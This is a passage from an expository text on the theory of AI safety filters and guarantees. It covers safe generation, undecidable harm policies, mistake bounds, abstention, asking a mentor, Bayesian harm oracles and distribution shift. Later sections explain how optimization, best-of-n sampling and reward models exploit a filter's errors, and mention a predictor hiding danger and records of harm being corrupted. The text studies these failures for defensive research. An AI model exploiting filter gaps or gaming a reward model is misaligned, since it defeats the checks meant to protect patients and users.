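The adversary starts with n equal to 1 and acts as if medicine is mostly safe. Whenever the learner produces a new medicine answer that would be safe for the current n, the adversary shows another cooking answer as wanted and another medicine answer as harmful, which raises n by one. If the learner eventually stops producing such answers, medicine is mostly safe and the learner has failed, because the wanted cooking answers have run out. If it never stops, n grows without limit, so medicine is harmful and the learner has given infinitely many harmful answers. No learner can identify the safe set here either,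 because one that did could generate from it.

Anastasopoulos and colleagues also argue that safe generation is at least as hard as identification. Suppose a program could always generate safely. To compare candidate sets A and B, we could give it A as the wanted set and B as the harmful set. If it reports that nothing safe is left, A lies inside B. A learner could use these comparisons to sort the candidates that fit its examples, smaller ones first, and name the first one. The examples eventually rule out any candidate that leaves out part of the true set, so Anastasopoulos and colleagues conclude that this learner would identify the true set.

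This last step has a gap. In the numbered messages example, identification is impossible even though we already know which candidates contain which others. Every candidate that is too small eventually drops out, but at any point other candidates that are too small remain. So the argument doesn't show that safe generation is as hard as identification, though the chatbot example shows directly that safe generation is sometimes impossible.

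Safe generation is possible if every candidate for K contains infinitely many items outside every candidate for H. The learner can work as follows:

1. Use Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method to choose a candidate for K. Eventually, this candidate always lies inside the true K.
2. Choose the lowest-numbered candidate for H that fits the H labels. The labels eventually rule out any candidate that leaves out part of the true H, so this choice settles on a set that contains all of it.
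3. Output a new item that is in the chosen K but not in the chosen H. By assumption there are infinitely many, and all of them are wanted and safe.

The chatbot example violates the assumption. If medicine is harmful, H includes all but n of the answers users would want if medicine were mostly safe.

Anastasopoulos and colleagues conclude that an overly broad definition of harm can itself make safe generation impossible. They also point out that safe generation is possible if K and H have only finitely many items in common, because each of those items eventually appears as an example and the learner never repeats an example. Real chatbots probably don't meet this condition, since most harmful requests can be worded in endlessly many ways.

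### Policies that no program can decide

So far, a program could always check whether a behavior belongs to a given candidate. For some definitions of harm, no program can do this, even with an exact written definition. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) consider a filter that inspects a language model's outputs. They call the set of forbidden outputs a policy. A policy is *decidable* if some program always finishes and correctly classifies every output as forbidden or allowed.

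If the model can produce any finite text, an exact filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable. If the policy is undecidable, any filter that blocks all forbidden outputs also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. If such a filter blocked only finitely many permitted outputs, we could make it exact by listing them as exceptions, which is impossible for an undecidable policy.

Whether a program would do harm if run is a typical undecidable question. Suppose a coding assistant must never write a script that deletes patient records. For any computation, someone could write a script that runs it without touching the records and then deletes them. This script is harmful only if the computation finishes. A filter that judged every script correctly could therefore be used to determine whether any given computation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for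 every computation.

| Policy | Can a program enforce it exactly? |
|---|---|
| Block text that contains a banned phrase | Yes |
| Block false statements of arithmetic and permit true ones | No |
| Block scripts that would ever take a harmful action | No |
| The same, if every script finishes within a time that can be calculated from its text | Yes, by running each script first |
| Stop a running script just before it takes a harmful action | Yes, if the monitor sees every action and can stop it |

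The last row suggests a practical alternative. The hospital could let the assistant write any script, but have a monitor block every deletion before it reaches the records. The monitor doesn't have to predict what a script will do, but it needs a list of harmful actions, so it can't help when the harm lies in the content of a message.

Amer and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't apply to models with a maximum output length, which all real models have. Such a model can produce only finitely many outputs, and an exact filter exists for any finite set. In principle, the filter could be a list of every forbidden output, but that doesn't mean anyone could find or store the list.

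The theorem also puts no lower limit on average error. For any pattern of use, some finite list of outputs accounts for 99.9 percent of what the model produces. A filter that permits only the safe outputs on that list never permits harm and blocks a safe output less than 0.1 percent of the time. Such a filter always exists, but for an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can build one for every list.

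Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that a rule against outputs with a certain meaning or effect state a tolerated error rate, a pattern of use and a type of attacker. The rate could then be checked with the methods for average error, at least for ordinary use.

### What "in the limit" leaves out

A guarantee in the limit has two serious weaknesses for safety. The learner can't tell whether it has already made its last mistake, and the guarantee doesn't bound the harm the learner does before then.

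*No-Regret Language Generation* (Li, Raman and Tewari, 2026) gives an example. Suppose all but finitely many messages are safe. The collection of possible sets of safe messages is countable, so a learner can eventually produce only safe messages. But after any number of rounds, the harmful messages could be exactly the ones it has produced so far.

It may be impossible to calculate how many examples a learner needs, so waiting for more isn't a reliable solution. Anastasopoulos and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Marcelo Arenas and others that this number can exceed any computable bound, even for some simple classes of sets.

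Researchers have recently started to count the mistakes. Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026), in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, limit the total number that a learner ever makes. For a finite collection, their method is as follows:

1. Give every candidate a weight of 1.
2. Output the new item with the highest score, where an item's score is the total weight of the candidates that contain it.
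3. When the next example arrives, discard every candidate that doesn't contain it.
4. Double the weight of each remaining candidate that doesn't contain the learner's last output. Then return to step 2.

The total weight never grows. The learner chose the item with the highest score, so the example that arrives can't have a higher one, and step 3 removes at least as much weight as step 4 adds. Every mistake doubles the weight of the true set, but that weight can't exceed the starting total, so with N candidates the learner makes at most log₂N mistakes. With 2²⁰ candidates, as in the earlier calculation for the pump, that is at most 20 mistakes, even though nobody tells the learner when it has made one.

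A limit on the number of mistakes doesn't determine when they happen. Suppose there are only two candidates and they have a million items in common. The learner makes at most one mistake, but the adversary can show the common items first and force the mistake in round 1,000,001. So a long record without harm is no evidence that the learner has finished making mistakes.

For an infinite list, the limit on mistakes depends on where the true set appears. If it is number i, a version of the method makes at most about 3 log₂i + 0.7 mistakes, or about 60 when i is one million. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' example, because a truth under which a million outputs are all harmful would have to be extremely far down the list. But the developer doesn't know i, so they can't use the formula to promise a specific limit in advance. Kleinberg and colleagues also found that, for some collections,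 any learner that stops making mistakes as early as the best earlier methods must make a number of mistakes roughly proportional to i.

A weaker goal allows mistakes to continue forever but limits their rate. Panigrahi and colleagues proved that this makes generation possible for some uncountable collections on which every learner must make infinitely many mistakes. For any rate above zero, there is a collection that a learner can handle at that rate but not at any lower one. For other collections, an adversary can prevent the learner from ever producing a correct item. The weaker goal doesn't help with countable collections, since a learner can already handle them with finitely many mistakes.

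A mistake rate that eventually falls to zero may still be high for the first million rounds. Li and colleagues therefore require a limit on mistakes in the first T rounds that holds whatever the true set is. They proved that such a limit exists, and grows only with the logarithm of T, if the class has a finite *Littlestone dimension*. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner that predicts labels one at a time and sees each correct label afterward. A finite VC dimension is enough for a PAC bound but not for this limit.

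For safety, I would prefer a learner that can prove when its outputs are safe. *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (Mansouri, Pour and colleagues, 2026) calls a collection *certifiably generatable* if a learner can always reach a point where it can prove that its outputs lie inside the closure of the examples. A developer could keep the system switched off until that point, and it would never produce harm, provided that the true set is in the collection and the examples are correct.

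Certification is possible exactly when every candidate has some finite set of examples whose closure is infinite. The pump meets this condition if its rates and durations can be any decimal numbers, because the smallest rectangle around two different safe settings contains infinitely many others. If there are only finitely many candidates, one well-chosen example is enough. Suppose the members of the true set are grouped by which candidates contain them. There are finitely many groups, so at least one is infinite. Any candidate that contains one member of that group contains the whole group, so one example from it certifies all the others.

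Certification can fail even when identification is easy. Suppose exactly one message in a numbered list is harmful, and the examples are all safe messages. A learner can always guess that the harmful message is the lowest-numbered one it hasn't seen, and eventually this guess will be right and stay right. But after any number of examples, any unseen message could still be the harmful one, so the closure contains only the examples, and the learner can't certify any other message as safe.

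If the learner can choose which messages to ask about, it can check them in order until it finds the harmful one, then certify the rest. As with the hidden harmful behavior earlier, this fails if there may be no harmful message.

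## Declining to judge and asking for help

A system can operate before it can certify a large set of behaviors. It can act on the cases its labels already settle and decline to judge the others, which it blocks or passes to a person.

### Known safe, known harmful and undecided

The version space divides the pump's settings into three parts. Some settings lie in every remaining candidate for the safe set and some lie in none. The candidates disagree about the rest. With the nurses' original five labels, safe at (4, 2), (6, 4) and (8, 3) and harmful at (12, 3) and (5, 8), the chart looks like this, with durations down the side and rates in milliliters per hour along the top:

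| | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **8 hours** | harmful | harmful | harmful | harmful | harmful | harmful | harmful |
| **6 hours** | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | harmful | harmful |
| **4 hours** | ? | safe | safe | safe | ? | harmful | harmful |
| **2 hours** | ? | safe | safe | safe | ? | harmful | harmful |
| **1 hour** | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | harmful | harmful |

The same reasoning that ruled out (13, 3) shows that everything at a rate of 12 or more, or a duration of 8 or more, is harmful. The undecided part includes both (9, 3), which is safe, and (11, 3), which is an overdose.

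For rectangles, the known safe settings are just the closure of the safe examples, so a pump that runs only these never permits harm in the realizable case. The harmful labels let the pump refuse some other settings without asking anyone, so nurses need to review only the undecided ones.

For some classes, harmful labels also enlarge the known safe part. With the two sedatives, the harmful pairs form a half-plane, so no safe pair can lie between two harmful ones. If a harmful pair, a safe pair and an unlabeled pair lie on a line in that order, the unlabeled pair must be safe.

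### Selective classification

A *selective classifier* may decline to answer. Its *coverage* is the share of cases it judges, and its *risk* is its error rate on those cases. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied classifiers whose risk must be zero. Their learner answers only where all the candidate classifiers that fit the labeled examples agree. No learner that guarantees zero risk can cover more, since any answer on a disputed case would be wrong under at least one candidate that might be true.

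The learner can judge (9, 3) without listing the candidates. It checks whether some rectangle fits all the labels with (9, 3) marked safe, and whether another fits them with (9, 3) marked harmful. If both exist, the setting is undecided.

How many labels this takes depends on how quickly the undecided part shrinks. For a finite class C, a proof similar to the earlier PAC calculation gives a limit:

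1. Take any group of candidates that disagree among themselves on more than a share ε of behaviors. These candidates can all survive only if every labeled example falls outside the disputed region, which has probability at most (1−ε)^m.
2. There are at most 2^|C| groups, so the chance that any such group is the version space is at most 2^|C|(1−ε)^m.
3. This is below δ whenever m ≥ (|C| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

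This bound contains |C| where the PAC bound contains ln|C|. For the pump's 2²⁰ candidates, with ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the number of labels needed rises from 18,500 to about 727 million. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that for some finite classes no zero-risk learner can do much better.

Many classes are far easier than this. Suppose the duration is fixed and only the highest safe rate is unknown. Take m labeled settings and one new one, all chosen at random. The new setting is undecided only if it has the highest rate among the safe settings or the lowest among the harmful ones. Since each of the m+1 settings is equally likely to be the new one, this happens with probability at most 2/(m+1). After 1,999 labels, the probability that the pump declines to judge a new setting is at most 1 in 1,000.

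The 2 in this formula is the *star number* of the class. A collection of behaviors qualifies for this measure if there is a starting candidate such that, for each behavior in the collection, some other candidate differs from the starting one on that behavior and no other in the collection. The star number is the size of the largest such collection. By the same argument, the expected undecided share is at most s/(m+1) when the star number is s. According to *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023), the star number completely characterizes the best rate that a zero-risk learner can guarantee without any information about the distribution.

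If at most one of a million behaviors is harmful, the star number is a million. For half-planes it is infinite, and El-Yaniv and Wiener describe a distribution on which a zero-risk learner must decline every new case. Real doses may be much easier to judge. If they follow a mixture of bell curves, the share of cases left undecided for half-planes shrinks nearly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of labeled examples.

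A developer can also accept some errors in exchange for more coverage. Suppose unanimity covers 60 percent of cases, and the ordinary PAC bound on the error rate is 1 percent when the learner answers every case. If the learner answers 80 percent of cases, El-Yaniv and Wiener's formula for finite classes limits the error rate on those cases to about 0.6 percent.

A zero-risk filter has to decline whenever classifiers that fit the labels disagree about a message, but deployed filters usually decline when a confidence score is low. A neural network can give a message a high score even though another network that fits the same labels would classify it the other way. Large networks can probably fit the labels while classifying any one unlabeled message either way, so a zero-risk filter based on them would have to send every unlabeled message to a person.

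In the agnostic case, later methods guarantee only that the learner's answers match those of the best candidate in the class, as *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (2017) explains. If that candidate permits an overdose, the learner may too.

### Learning in an order someone else chooses

The estimate of 2/(m+1) assumes that settings arrive at random. In that case, a pump learning the highest safe rate would ask about at most 14 of 1,000 settings on average. But if the settings are all safe and arrive in order of increasing rate, the pump has to ask about all 1,000, because each new rate is higher than any labeled so far.

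*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced a framework for this harder setting. For each case, the learner must either give an accurate answer or output "I don't know", after which it receives the answer. The framework limits how many times the learner may output "I don't know", whatever order the cases come in. Li, Littman and Walsh designed it for systems whose exploration affects which examples they see next, which makes random sampling a poor assumption.

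For a finite class with correct labels, the learner can answer when all remaining candidates agree and otherwise decline to judge. Each time it declines, the correct label rules out at least one candidate, so a learner that starts with N candidates declines at most N−1 times. For the pump's 2²⁰ rectangles, that is about a million times.

Allowing a single mistake greatly reduces this number. The learner answers with the majority of candidates whenever the minority has at most 1,024 members, and otherwise says "I don't know." Each "I don't know" removes more than 1,024 candidates, so the learner says it fewer than 1,024 times before the mistake. After the mistake, at most 1,024 candidates remain, and the learner can finish with the cautious method. In total, it says "I don't know" about 2,000 times. This would be a very good trade for most applications, but not for one where the mistake might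 be a fatal overdose.

### New cases from another source

Suppose a hospital trains a pump on labels from its adult wards and then moves it to a children's ward. A zero-risk filter stays safe after the move but may decline nearly everything. In 2020, Shafi Goldwasser, Adam Kalai, Yael Kalai and Omar Montasser found a method that accepts a few errors and works for every class with finite VC dimension, including half-planes. It needs labeled examples from the old source and a batch of unlabeled cases from the new one. In outline, it works as follows:

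1. Train a filter that fits all the labels.
2. Search for another candidate that also fits all the labels but disagrees with the filter on more than a share ε of the new batch.
3. Reject the cases on which they disagree. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the cases that are left, until no such candidate exists.

When the search ends, the filter is wrong on at most a share ε of the batch. The true safe set fits all the labels, so if it disagreed with the filter on more of the remaining cases than that, the search would have found it. The bound holds even if an attacker who knows the algorithm chose every case in the batch.

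The method also rarely rejects the kind of case it trained on. Each round removes a region that contains none of the labeled examples, so probably few adult-ward cases fall in that region. Each round also rejects more than a share ε of the batch, so there are at most 1/ε rounds, which limits the total rejected. Ignoring logarithms and constants, both the error on the new batch and the rejection rate on adult-ward cases can be as low as √(d/m), where d is the VC dimension and m is the number of labels. For a VC dimension of 4, reducing both to 1 percent takes on the order of 40,000 labels, compared with 400 for an ordinary PAC bound.

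With ε at 1 percent and a batch of 10,000, the guarantee still permits up to 100 harmful settings to get through. The method can also reject any share of the new batch, so an attacker could overwhelm reviewers with unusual cases.

*Testable learning with distribution shift*, which Adam Klivans, Konstantinos Stavropoulos and Arsen Vasilyan introduced in 2024, instead accepts or rejects the new source as a whole. The learner tests unlabeled cases from the children's ward. If they pass, the filter's error there is low with high probability. The new cases must also pass, with high probability, whenever they have the same distribution as the old ones, so the learner can't reject every source.

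In principle, the test could search for two candidates that fit the labels but disagree on many new cases. That search can be computationally infeasible, so the practical contribution is a set of fast tests for particular classes. For half-spaces, the algorithm compares simple statistics, such as averages and correlations, and estimates how many new cases fall close to the learned boundary. It is guaranteed to be efficient only if the labeled cases follow a known distribution, such as a bell curve. If the test fails, the filter may still be good, but the hospital would need another way to justify using it.

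### Exploring without unsafe actions

A robot that learns by trial and error has to visit new situations to find out which actions are safe there, and it may do harm while doing so. In *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022) showed how a robot can explore without ever taking an unsafe action. Their algorithm, SABRE, uses only safe-or-unsafe labels that a person provides between the robot's runs.

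Their example is a cleaning robot that must not fall down the stairs. SABRE keeps a version space of safety rules, each of which classifies every action in every situation, and proceeds as follows:

1. List the policies that are safe under every remaining rule.
2. Using only those policies, train the robot to reach situations where the rules disagree about some action.
3. After each batch of runs, ask the person about the disputed actions in the situations the robot visited. Discard the rules that conflict with the answers.
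4. After several batches, update the list of safe policies and go back to step 1.
5. At the end, choose the policy on the list that cleans best.

The robot would also be safe if it just cleaned as well as it could and asked whenever a disputed situation came up. But it might rarely see the situations it needs to learn about, so Bennett and colleagues could not prove how quickly it would improve this way. SABRE seeks out disputed situations, and one full round of its procedure for each step of a run is enough to learn the safety of nearly everything a safe policy could encounter.

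The robot is guaranteed never to act unsafely, regardless of luck in sampling. With high probability, its final policy is also close to the best safe one. If ε is the tolerated loss in performance, the number of runs grows at least as fast as 1/ε, but the number of labels grows only with ln(1/ε). Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies the runs by at least 100 and the labels by about 3.

SABRE relies on several assumptions:

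- The true safety rule belongs to a known class with finite VC dimension, and the person labels correctly.
- The robot starts with one policy that is always safe, such as not moving.
- A standard learning algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy for any goal while using only the policies it is given.
- A limited number of policies can together cover all the situations that safe policies reach.
- Nearly correct rules disagree on only a small share of situations. (This is a limit on the disagreement coefficient.)

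Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE in a small simulated environment with four actions and runs of five steps. Over 7,000 runs, it never acted unsafely and requested labels for only about 0.2 percent of the situation-action pairs it encountered. An ordinary learning algorithm performed similarly by the end but took many unsafe actions. The environment was designed to suit the theory, so the test shows that the algorithm can work, but not that it would work in a house.

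The assumption of an always-safe policy fails for many machines. *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto, 2024) gives the example of a car traveling at 100 kilometers per hour, one meter from a brick wall. No action is safe by then, so the car must slow down earlier. The paper's method instead assumes a known conservative policy that keeps the machine's situation from changing quickly, such as driving at a low constant speed. It also assumes that safety depends on a weighted sum of known features that change smoothly. Its guarantee holds with high probability, whereas SABRE's is certain.

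### Asking a mentor

An agent that can't retreat to a safe policy might still be able to ask an expert what to do. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that faces T situations in a row. In each one, it acts on its own or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. The product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe in all T situations, and its *regret* is the mentor's chance minus its own.

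*Local generalization* is the assumption that taking the mentor's action for situation x′ in situation x instead raises the risk of catastrophe by at most L times the distance between x and x′, for some constant L. Even under this assumption, an agent that asks for help in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case.

The proof divides the situations into many narrow bands. Suppose a pump must choose between two drugs for each of a million patients, based on a test result between 0 and 1. The results fall into 10,000 equal bands, and knowing the right drug in one band doesn't help predict the right drug in the next. The wrong drug is harmless at the edges of a band and most dangerous in the middle. With L = 1, the wrong drug's average risk is one in 40,000.

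If the pump asks for help 1,000 times, it gets no information about at least 9,000 bands and picks the wrong drug for about half the patients in them, or about 450,000 patients. Its chance of avoiding every catastrophe is about one in 77,000. A mentor who knows the right drug for every band would never cause a catastrophe.

The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable online. This means either that the class has finite Littlestone dimension, or that it has finite VC dimension and the situations aren't too concentrated on a few possibilities. Plaut and colleagues then give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both approach zero as T grows. It has two parts:

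- **Prediction.** The agent gives each candidate policy a weight and uses the weights to choose an action. It asks the mentor at random times and lowers the weights of the policies that would have chosen differently. This keeps the number of mistakes small.
- **A familiarity test.** Before acting, the agent looks for a past situation in which it asked and the mentor took the action it now proposes. If the nearest one is farther away than a threshold, it asks again.

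The familiarity test limits the added risk of each mistake to L times the threshold, because the mentor chose the same action in a nearby situation. The agent can therefore make many mistakes, as long as each is close to something the mentor did, whereas a zero-risk selective classifier can't make any.

The agent has to ask a great many questions to cover the space of situations with examples. The figures here use the improved bounds from the group's 2025 paper and ignore constants and logarithms. If two numbers describe each situation, over a million rounds the agent makes about 10 mistakes, each with an added risk of 1 percent, and asks in 10 percent of rounds. Over a trillion rounds, the total added risk and the rate of asking both fall to about 1 percent. If ten numbers describe each situation, the rate of asking would take 10⁴⁴ rounds to fall to about 1 percent.

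### When actions change what comes next

In the 2024 model, the agent and the mentor are compared on the same situations, so a survivable mistake doesn't affect how the agent's later performance is measured. The comparison therefore misses the failure of an agent that avoids disaster but gets stuck where it can never do anything useful. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) compare the rewards of an agent and a mentor who start in the same place and then act separately, with no resets.

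Without help, no algorithm can succeed at this. If one of two untried buttons leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, an agent that can only experiment has no way to know which to press. With a mentor, local generalization and a class that is learnable online, the same algorithm's average reward per round approaches the mentor's, and the rate at which it asks for help falls to zero, as before.

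The proof treats any departure from where the mentor's action would have led as a small probability of catastrophe. By the earlier result, the sum of these probabilities approaches zero, so the agent's path stays statistically close to the mentor's. The gap in total reward is then at most about T times a quantity that approaches zero, so the average gap also approaches zero.

Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It assumes the agent can measure exactly how different two situations are, and a good measure may be hard to find. If the risk of cancer jumps when a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 millimeters, then spots of 3 and 3.1 millimeters have to count as very different. The agent also copies the mentor's mistakes, such as the overdose the nurses consider safe out of habit.

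### The most pessimistic plausible theory

So far, a candidate has either fit the labels or been ruled out. When evidence is noisy, it is more natural to give each candidate a probability. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that weighs many *theories*, each of which predicts the observations and the chance that an action does harm. The system starts with a *prior* probability for each theory and updates it to a *posterior* probability as evidence arrives. It blocks an action if any sufficiently plausible theory predicts too high a chance of harm.

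The system ranks theories by posterior probability to decide which are plausible enough. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The table shows an example for one proposed dose, with α = 5 percent.

| Theory | Posterior | Combined | Predicted chance of harm | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 0.1% | Yes |
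| B | 30% | 90% | 0.5% | Yes |
| C | 8% | 98% | 20% | Yes |
| D | 2% | 100% | 90% | No |

The average prediction, weighted by probability, is 3.6 percent. The cautious estimate is 20 percent, from theory C. A pump that blocks any dose with more than a 5 percent chance of harm would give this dose if it used the average but block it if it used the cautious estimate.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1−δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the cautious estimate, however long the system runs. The observations don't have to be independent. The proof takes two steps:

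1. Under the true theory, 1 divided by that theory's posterior can't increase on average over time. The chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is therefore at most δ. So, with probability at least 1−δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior.
2. If α is smaller than δ times that prior, the true theory always stays among the theories kept, and the highest prediction among them is at least as high as its own.

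The second step makes the method very cautious. If the true theory has a prior of one in 1,000, 99 percent confidence requires α to be below one in 100,000. Theory D would then count as plausible, and the estimate would rise to 90 percent. If the theories are the pump's 2²⁰ rectangles, all equally likely at first, and the labels have no errors, α must be so small that the system keeps every rectangle in the version space. It then permits only what all of them contain, as the zero-risk selective classifier does.

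Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that exploded if a reward was too high. With a small α, the system caused few explosions but rejected almost every action and earned little. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and often caused explosions. For values in between, it performed about as well as a system that used the average prediction, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

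### Is the truth among the theories?

The bound requires the true theory to be on the system's list with a prior above zero. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* objects that nobody can check this independently. To know that the list contains an accurate account of the world, at the level of detail that matters for harm, we would already need to know that the system's picture of the world is adequate, which is much of what a safety guarantee was supposed to establish. The essay also points out that harm must be a well-defined event to which every theory assigns a probability.

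The objection to unverifiable assumptions is sound and applies equally to SABRE and zero-risk selective classification. In the earlier example of the pump with a limit on total dose, a system that considers only rectangles can permit an overdose even when every label is correct. Bengio and colleagues note that when the true theory is missing and the observations are independent, the posterior settles on the theories closest to the truth. But the closest theory overall can still underestimate the risk of a particular action.

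The problem of specifying harm has a partial answer. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when someone records harm. As long as the records are accurate, both theories fit the evidence equally well, so with a small enough α the system keeps both. It can then refuse an action that would corrupt the records, because the first theory still predicts harm. This works only until the records first go wrong. If they have been wrong for years, the evidence already favors the theory that predicts what gets recorded.

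*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes a narrower claim, defining safety relative to what a system could reasonably conclude from its data rather than to the true state of the world. Its main theorem concerns whether training is likely to produce a predictor that systematically hides danger. The paper excludes harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data, and acknowledges that its theorems don't settle whether the data are enough to recognize the relevant hazards. This makes the guarantee easier to defend, but it doesn't answer the essay's objection about the true theory.

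One proposal for specifying harm is to train the system to estimate whether statements in ordinary language are true. The system would treat most text as evidence only that someone made a claim. A developer could then ask for the probability that an action will injure a patient, without first labeling thousands of injuries. This assumes that the system would interpret "injure" as people intend.

The 2026 design also compares the predicted harm of answering with that of declining, and declines only if answering is worse by more than a set margin. The other methods mostly treat declining as harmless or assume that a safe alternative exists. But an infusion pump that withheld every uncertain dose could leave a patient without treatment.

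## When the cases in use differ from the labeled ones

A PAC bound or a clean test describes how well a filter handles behaviors like the labeled ones. In use, the filter may face different behaviors, such as those from a new ward, a new group of users, or a model optimized to score well. If the harmful behaviors it misses become more common, it will miss more harm.

### The density ratio

The *density ratio* of a behavior is how many times more likely it is in use than in the labeled data. Suppose no behavior has a ratio above C. Let P(x) be the probability of behavior x in the labeled data, Q(x) its probability in use, and M the set of harmful behaviors that the filter permits.

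1. The chance of a missed harm in use is Q(M), the sum of Q(x) over every x in M.
2. Each Q(x) is at most C × P(x).
3. So Q(M) is at most C × P(M).

If no case is more than C times as common in use as in testing, the rate of missed harm in use is at most C times the rate in testing. Suppose 0.1 percent of test settings are overdoses that the pump permits, and the hospital moves the pump to an emergency department where no setting is more than five times as common as before. At most 0.5 percent of settings there will be overdoses that the pump permits. To promise a rate of at most 0.1 percent in the new department, developers have to show a rate of at most 0.02 percent in the old one. By the rule of three, this takes 15,000 tests without an error, instead of the 3,000 needed to show 0.1 percent.

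The real increase can be much smaller than the limit. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a language model given standard training on people's preferences answered harmfully 29.7 percent of the time in harm categories that were rare in its training data and 16.5 percent of the time in common ones. The rare categories made up 14 percent of the training prompts but 38.6 percent of the test prompts, a ratio of about 2.8. If each group's failure rate were the same on training prompts as on test prompts, this shift would raise the overall rate from about 18 percent to 22 percent. The limit is 51 percent, because it has to cover the case where every failure is in a category that grew.

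The inequality has two conditions. A behavior that is harmful in one place must be harmful in the other, and C must be finite. If a behavior never occurs in the labeled data, its ratio is infinite and the measured error rate says nothing about it. For free text, where nearly every message is new, nobody can measure the largest ratio directly. (The ratio r for biased incident reports works the same way, with 1/r in place of C.)

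### Picking the best of n

Developers can calculate a limit on C when they cause the change themselves. In *best-of-n sampling*, for example, a language model writes n answers to a request and a scoring program picks the highest-scoring one. The final answer can be x only if at least one of the n answers is x. The chance of that is at most n × P(x), where P(x) is the chance that a single answer is x, so C is at most n.

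*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability that best-of-n picks an answer x. If F is the chance that a single draft scores no higher than x, and F⁻ is the chance that it scores strictly lower, this probability is Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ. Its ratio to P(x) is largest for the answers with the highest scores.

Suppose 0.1 percent of a model's ordinary answers are harmful but pass the filter. In the worst case, the scoring program ranks all of these above every other answer. Best-of-n then picks one of them whenever the n drafts include any.

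| Drafts per request | Limit from the inequality | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% |
| 10,000 | none | 99.995% |

At n = 1,000, the inequality gives no guarantee, and the exact worst case is little better. If the scores were unrelated to missed harm, the rate would stay at 0.1 percent, and if harmful answers tended to score badly, it would fall. We cannot tell from the measured rate alone which of these will happen.

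### Limits on average divergence

Developers who train a model further often limit how far it moves from the original by a measure called *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

KL = Σ Q(x) ln(Q(x)/P(x))

The KL divergence is the logarithm of the density ratio, averaged over the new model's behaviors and measured in nats. It is zero if the model has not changed, and at most ln C if no ratio exceeds C. But a low KL does not cap the ratio for any particular behavior, since an average can be low even when a few values are very large.

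It does limit how common a rare event can become. Let p be the probability of some event under the original model and q its probability under the new one.

1. Sort all behaviors into two groups, those where the event happens and those where it doesn't. Merging behaviors into groups can never increase the KL, so the KL is at least q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/(1−p)).
2. This expression equals q ln(1/p), plus a term that is never negative, minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. That entropy is at most ln 2.
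3. So the KL is at least q ln(1/p) − ln 2, which rearranges to

q ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/p)

If p is one in a million and the KL is 10 nats, the limit on the event's probability is 10.69/13.82, or 77 percent. This limit is close to tight, since the highest probability possible with a KL of 10 nats is about 76 percent. If the density ratio never exceeded e¹⁰, or about 22,000, the event's probability would be at most 2.2 percent.

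KL divergence is an average, so a bound on it can allow much larger increases in the probability of a rare event than best-of-n sampling can produce. Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL divergence of best-of-n is at most ln n − (n−1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. That bound alone would allow a one-in-a-million event to reach a probability of 48 percent. But best-of-n makes any event at most n times as likely, which limits the probability to 0.1 percent.

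### Why optimization finds a filter's errors

Suppose the hospital adds a program that always chooses the fastest infusion the pump permits. The pump's learned rectangle reaches 11 milliliters per hour, which is 1 above the safe limit. Nurses choose a rate between 10 and 11 once in 1,000 times, so a test on their settings finds 0.1 percent missed harm. The program always chooses 11, so every infusion it gives is an overdose.

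The program finds the filter's errors by maximizing speed, without any information about harm, because the fastest settings the filter permits are ones it should have blocked. Many safety limits restrict something that is otherwise useful, such as speed, profit or a more complete answer. An error that permits more of it gives an optimizer a better option than any correct decision would.

*Reward models*, which are trained on human judgments to predict how good an answer is, have the same weakness. Developers use them to choose between answers or to train a language model. If a reward model's predictions were never off by more than some amount e, the answer with the highest predicted reward would be at most 2e worse than the best one available. But training and testing normally establish only that the average error is low on answers the original language model tends to give.

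Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out what a low average error is worth. Regret here is how much worse the chosen answers are than those of some better policy. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret of best-of-n is at most

K/n + ε√n

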